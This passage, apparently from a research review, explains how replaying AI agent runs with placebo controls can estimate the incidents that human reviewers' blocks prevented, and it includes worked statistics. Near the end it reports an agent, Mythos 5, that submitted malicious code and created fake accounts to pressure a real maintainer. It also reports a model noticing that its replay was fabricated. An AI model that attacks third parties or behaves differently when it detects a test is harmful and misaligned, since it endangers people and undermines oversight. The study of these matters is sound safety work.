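Replaying a run also requires a way to execute the steps after the change. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace one step of a failed run and work out whether the run would then have succeeded. They execute the code for programming tasks, but use a model to predict the outcome for arithmetic, web questions and medical browsing. As a result, 354 of the 555 repairs they report depend on a model's prediction, much as g-formula estimates depend on fitted equations.

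### Which action to replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay to find the step that caused a failure. The tool keeps the steps before a chosen point, has the agent decide again there, and runs the task to its end many times. Because a new decision at one step also changes every later step, an early, irrelevant step can seem to matter. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new decision still changes the result. Estimating the never-intervene rate doesn't have this problem, since a company wants to know the combined effect of everything that follows.

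But having the agent decide again would badly underestimate the harm that a block prevented. The reviewer stepped in because the agent had proposed a particular command. If the agent would propose that command in only one of five attempts from the same state, four replays would probably avoid the danger. The replay should start with the blocked command, and Shah's tool has an option to force a chosen action. Shah has checked the method only on small artificial models with known answers, and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

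### ReplayRCA and its placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies agents that work in the simulated back office of an online shop. They refund late deliveries, handle product recalls and correct stock records, while avoiding traps such as outdated policies and customers with the same name. A program then compares the refunds, stock and emails with the correct result.

The benchmark, published in October 2026, tests whether another model can find and fix the mistake in a failed run. That model reads the whole run, 66 steps on average, and selects one step and a replacement action for it. The software rebuilds the state before that step by rerunning every recorded action, and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte. It then executes the replacement, and the original agent continues alone. Canale and Soulis repeat this five times.

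They also run a placebo, which puts the agent's own original action back at the same step, again with five fresh continuations. The score is

(success rate with the replacement) − (success rate with the original action).

The placebo, which replays the agent's original action, is necessary because agents act partly at random, so a run that failed once may succeed the next time. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A method that changed nothing would therefore appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures if it weren't compared with a placebo. When it was, it scored −0.6 points, which is practically zero. In one task, a model's correction succeeded in none of five continuations while the agent's own action succeeded in three, so the correction apparently made things worse.

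*Repair or Resample* (2026) found a similar effect in teams of agents doing web tasks. Restarting failed tasks without any guidance "repaired" 6.9% of them, more than methods that first had a model criticise the failure did.

A company that wants to know how much harm its reviewers prevented needs the same control with the roles reversed. The real run contained a block, so the placebo is a replay that keeps the block. The difference between the replays with and without the block then excludes both luck and any side effect of restoring the state.

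### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs as they unfolded. They used 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and didn't tell the supervisors which were which. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The table covers the 62 failing runs, with gains in percentage points over the placebo.

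| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain when supervising live | Gain when diagnosing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 | 37.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 | 45.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but was the weakest live supervisor. The gap of 14.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). In 81% of its live interventions, it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to step in earliest. The agent still had to make the decision itself after the intervention and could repeat its mistake.

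The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap, so this may be specific to one model. It is still a reason not to choose reviewers by how well they explain past incidents. The table also shows that the number of interventions is a poor guide to how much a supervisor helps. All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run, but they differed by up to 15 points in how much they helped.

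None of these figures is a rate for deployed agents. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agent tended to repeat and kept only runs that usually ended the same way after a restart, so ordinary runs would be less predictable.

### A hundred blocked commands

Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks. Reviewers block one command in each of 100 tasks and don't intervene in any other way. The log contains 12 incidents, 10 in tasks without a block and 2 in blocked tasks, where the agent caused harm another way. The as-reviewed rate is 1.2 incidents per 1,000 tasks. The company replays each of the 100 blocked tasks five times without the block and five times with it.

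| | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | 500 | 500 |
| Replays with an incident | 150 | 10 |
| Expected incidents in the 100 tasks | 30 | 2 |

The blocks prevented about 28 incidents. Adding these to the 12 in the log gives 40, so the never-intervene rate is about 4 per 1,000. Counting every block as a prevented incident would have given 11.2 per 1,000. The replays with the block also match the 2 incidents that happened in those tasks, which is some evidence that the restored environment behaves like the real one.

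Five replays from the same state tend to end the same way, so the 500 replays without the block provide much less information than 500 independent ones would. Suppose that, of the 100 blocked commands, 20 cause an incident in all five replays, 20 cause one in two or three, and 60 never do. An analyst who treats every replay as independent would report 30 expected incidents, plus or minus 4. The margin grows to plus or minus 8 if the analyst treats each blocked command as one unit.

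The number of blocks and the number of incidents in untouched tasks would also vary from one batch of 10,000 tasks to the next. Allowing for this, the total is 40 plus or minus 12 incidents, or 2.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 tasks. Fifty replays of each command would barely narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks arose. More replays would help the company judge a particular command, because a command that caused no incident in five replays could still have up to a 45% chance of causing one.

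### Removing every intervention, not just one

Adding prevented incidents to recorded ones gives the incident rate we would see if reviewers never intervened only if the replays remove every intervention, including later ones in the same run. The company should restore each task to its state just before the first intervention, let the agent finish without intervention, and count the task once.

In the original coding example, the log has 620 incidents, and the true number without reviewers is 1,720. If an analyst replays each intervention separately and leaves the rest of the reviewing in place, the plan corrections appear to prevent 140 incidents and the second interventions 720. Adding these to the 620 logged incidents gives an estimate of 1,480. This is too low because when a plan correction is removed, reviewers still catch many of the dangerous edits it would have prevented.

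Suppose instead that the analyst replays each task from its plan correction with no further review, finds that 620 incidents were prevented, and then adds the same 720 for the second interventions. The total of 1,960 is too high because it counts some second interventions twice. Of the 720 incidents, 240 belong to tasks that also had a plan correction, and removing them gives the correct total of 1,720.

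If the agent carries a notebook from one task to the next, the company also has to replay the later tasks.

### What a replay can't restore

Even a purely technical restoration can go wrong unnoticed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a test on 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed script in place of the agent. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and saving it removed every difference.

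Restored runs can differ from live ones and still give the right incident rate, as long as incidents are equally frequent in both. In this experiment the final result was the same in all 24 states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored runs with live ones before changing anything, and reporting how well they agree in the sense the question requires. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. In a small test Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran, identical requests with the same seed never produced the same reply.

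Researchers replaying an agent's run can't return the other people involved to their earlier state. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from a summary written just before the malicious submission. They couldn't involve the maintainer or the live website again, so another model with no internet access made up the responses to the agent's commands. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after they added 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. This is strong evidence about what the agent would attempt, but it can't show whether a real maintainer would have accepted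 the code.

Simulated responses also depend on a model of the environment, which can be wrong just as the other fitted models can. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and later compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. They also had a model regenerate its own replies, a check much like the placebo, and traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

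A separate study of coding agents gave the model that simulated the tools extra material, including the original transcript and the matching version of the code. Another model then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar in the simulated and real runs. This is encouraging for coding, where much of the environment consists of files that a company can save.

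An agent may notice that its surroundings in a replay aren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays for this reason, and in a related test it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. As in other tests, this awareness can raise or lower the measured harm. Starting from a real history makes a replay harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues used a detector that labelled 5.12% of their regenerated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones and about 99% or more of conventional tests. But those conversations needed only one new reply, and an agent that works for hours in a sandbox has many more chances to notice.

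Companies update and withdraw the models they host. Canale and Soulis point out that users can keep a fixed version of a model with published weights, but not of a hosted one. A company that relies on a hosted model should therefore replay blocked commands within days. A replay with a later model would estimate that model's risk, and only in situations that the original agent got into.

The harm may also be missing from a sandbox. A replay can show that the agent deleted a folder, but not whether a customer needed it. A replay that ends with the task also won't show a fault that takes a week to appear. The company can't add incidents from the replays to those in the log unless both use the same definition of an incident.

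When only some blocks can be replayed, the company can still report a range. Suppose 15 of the 100 blocked commands can't be replayed because they would have sent messages to customers, and replays of the other 85 give 24 expected incidents. Adding the 10 incidents in untouched tasks gives a total of 34 if none of the 15 would have led to an incident, and 49 if all would have. The never-intervene rate is therefore 3.4 to 4.9 per 1,000, before allowing for sampling error.
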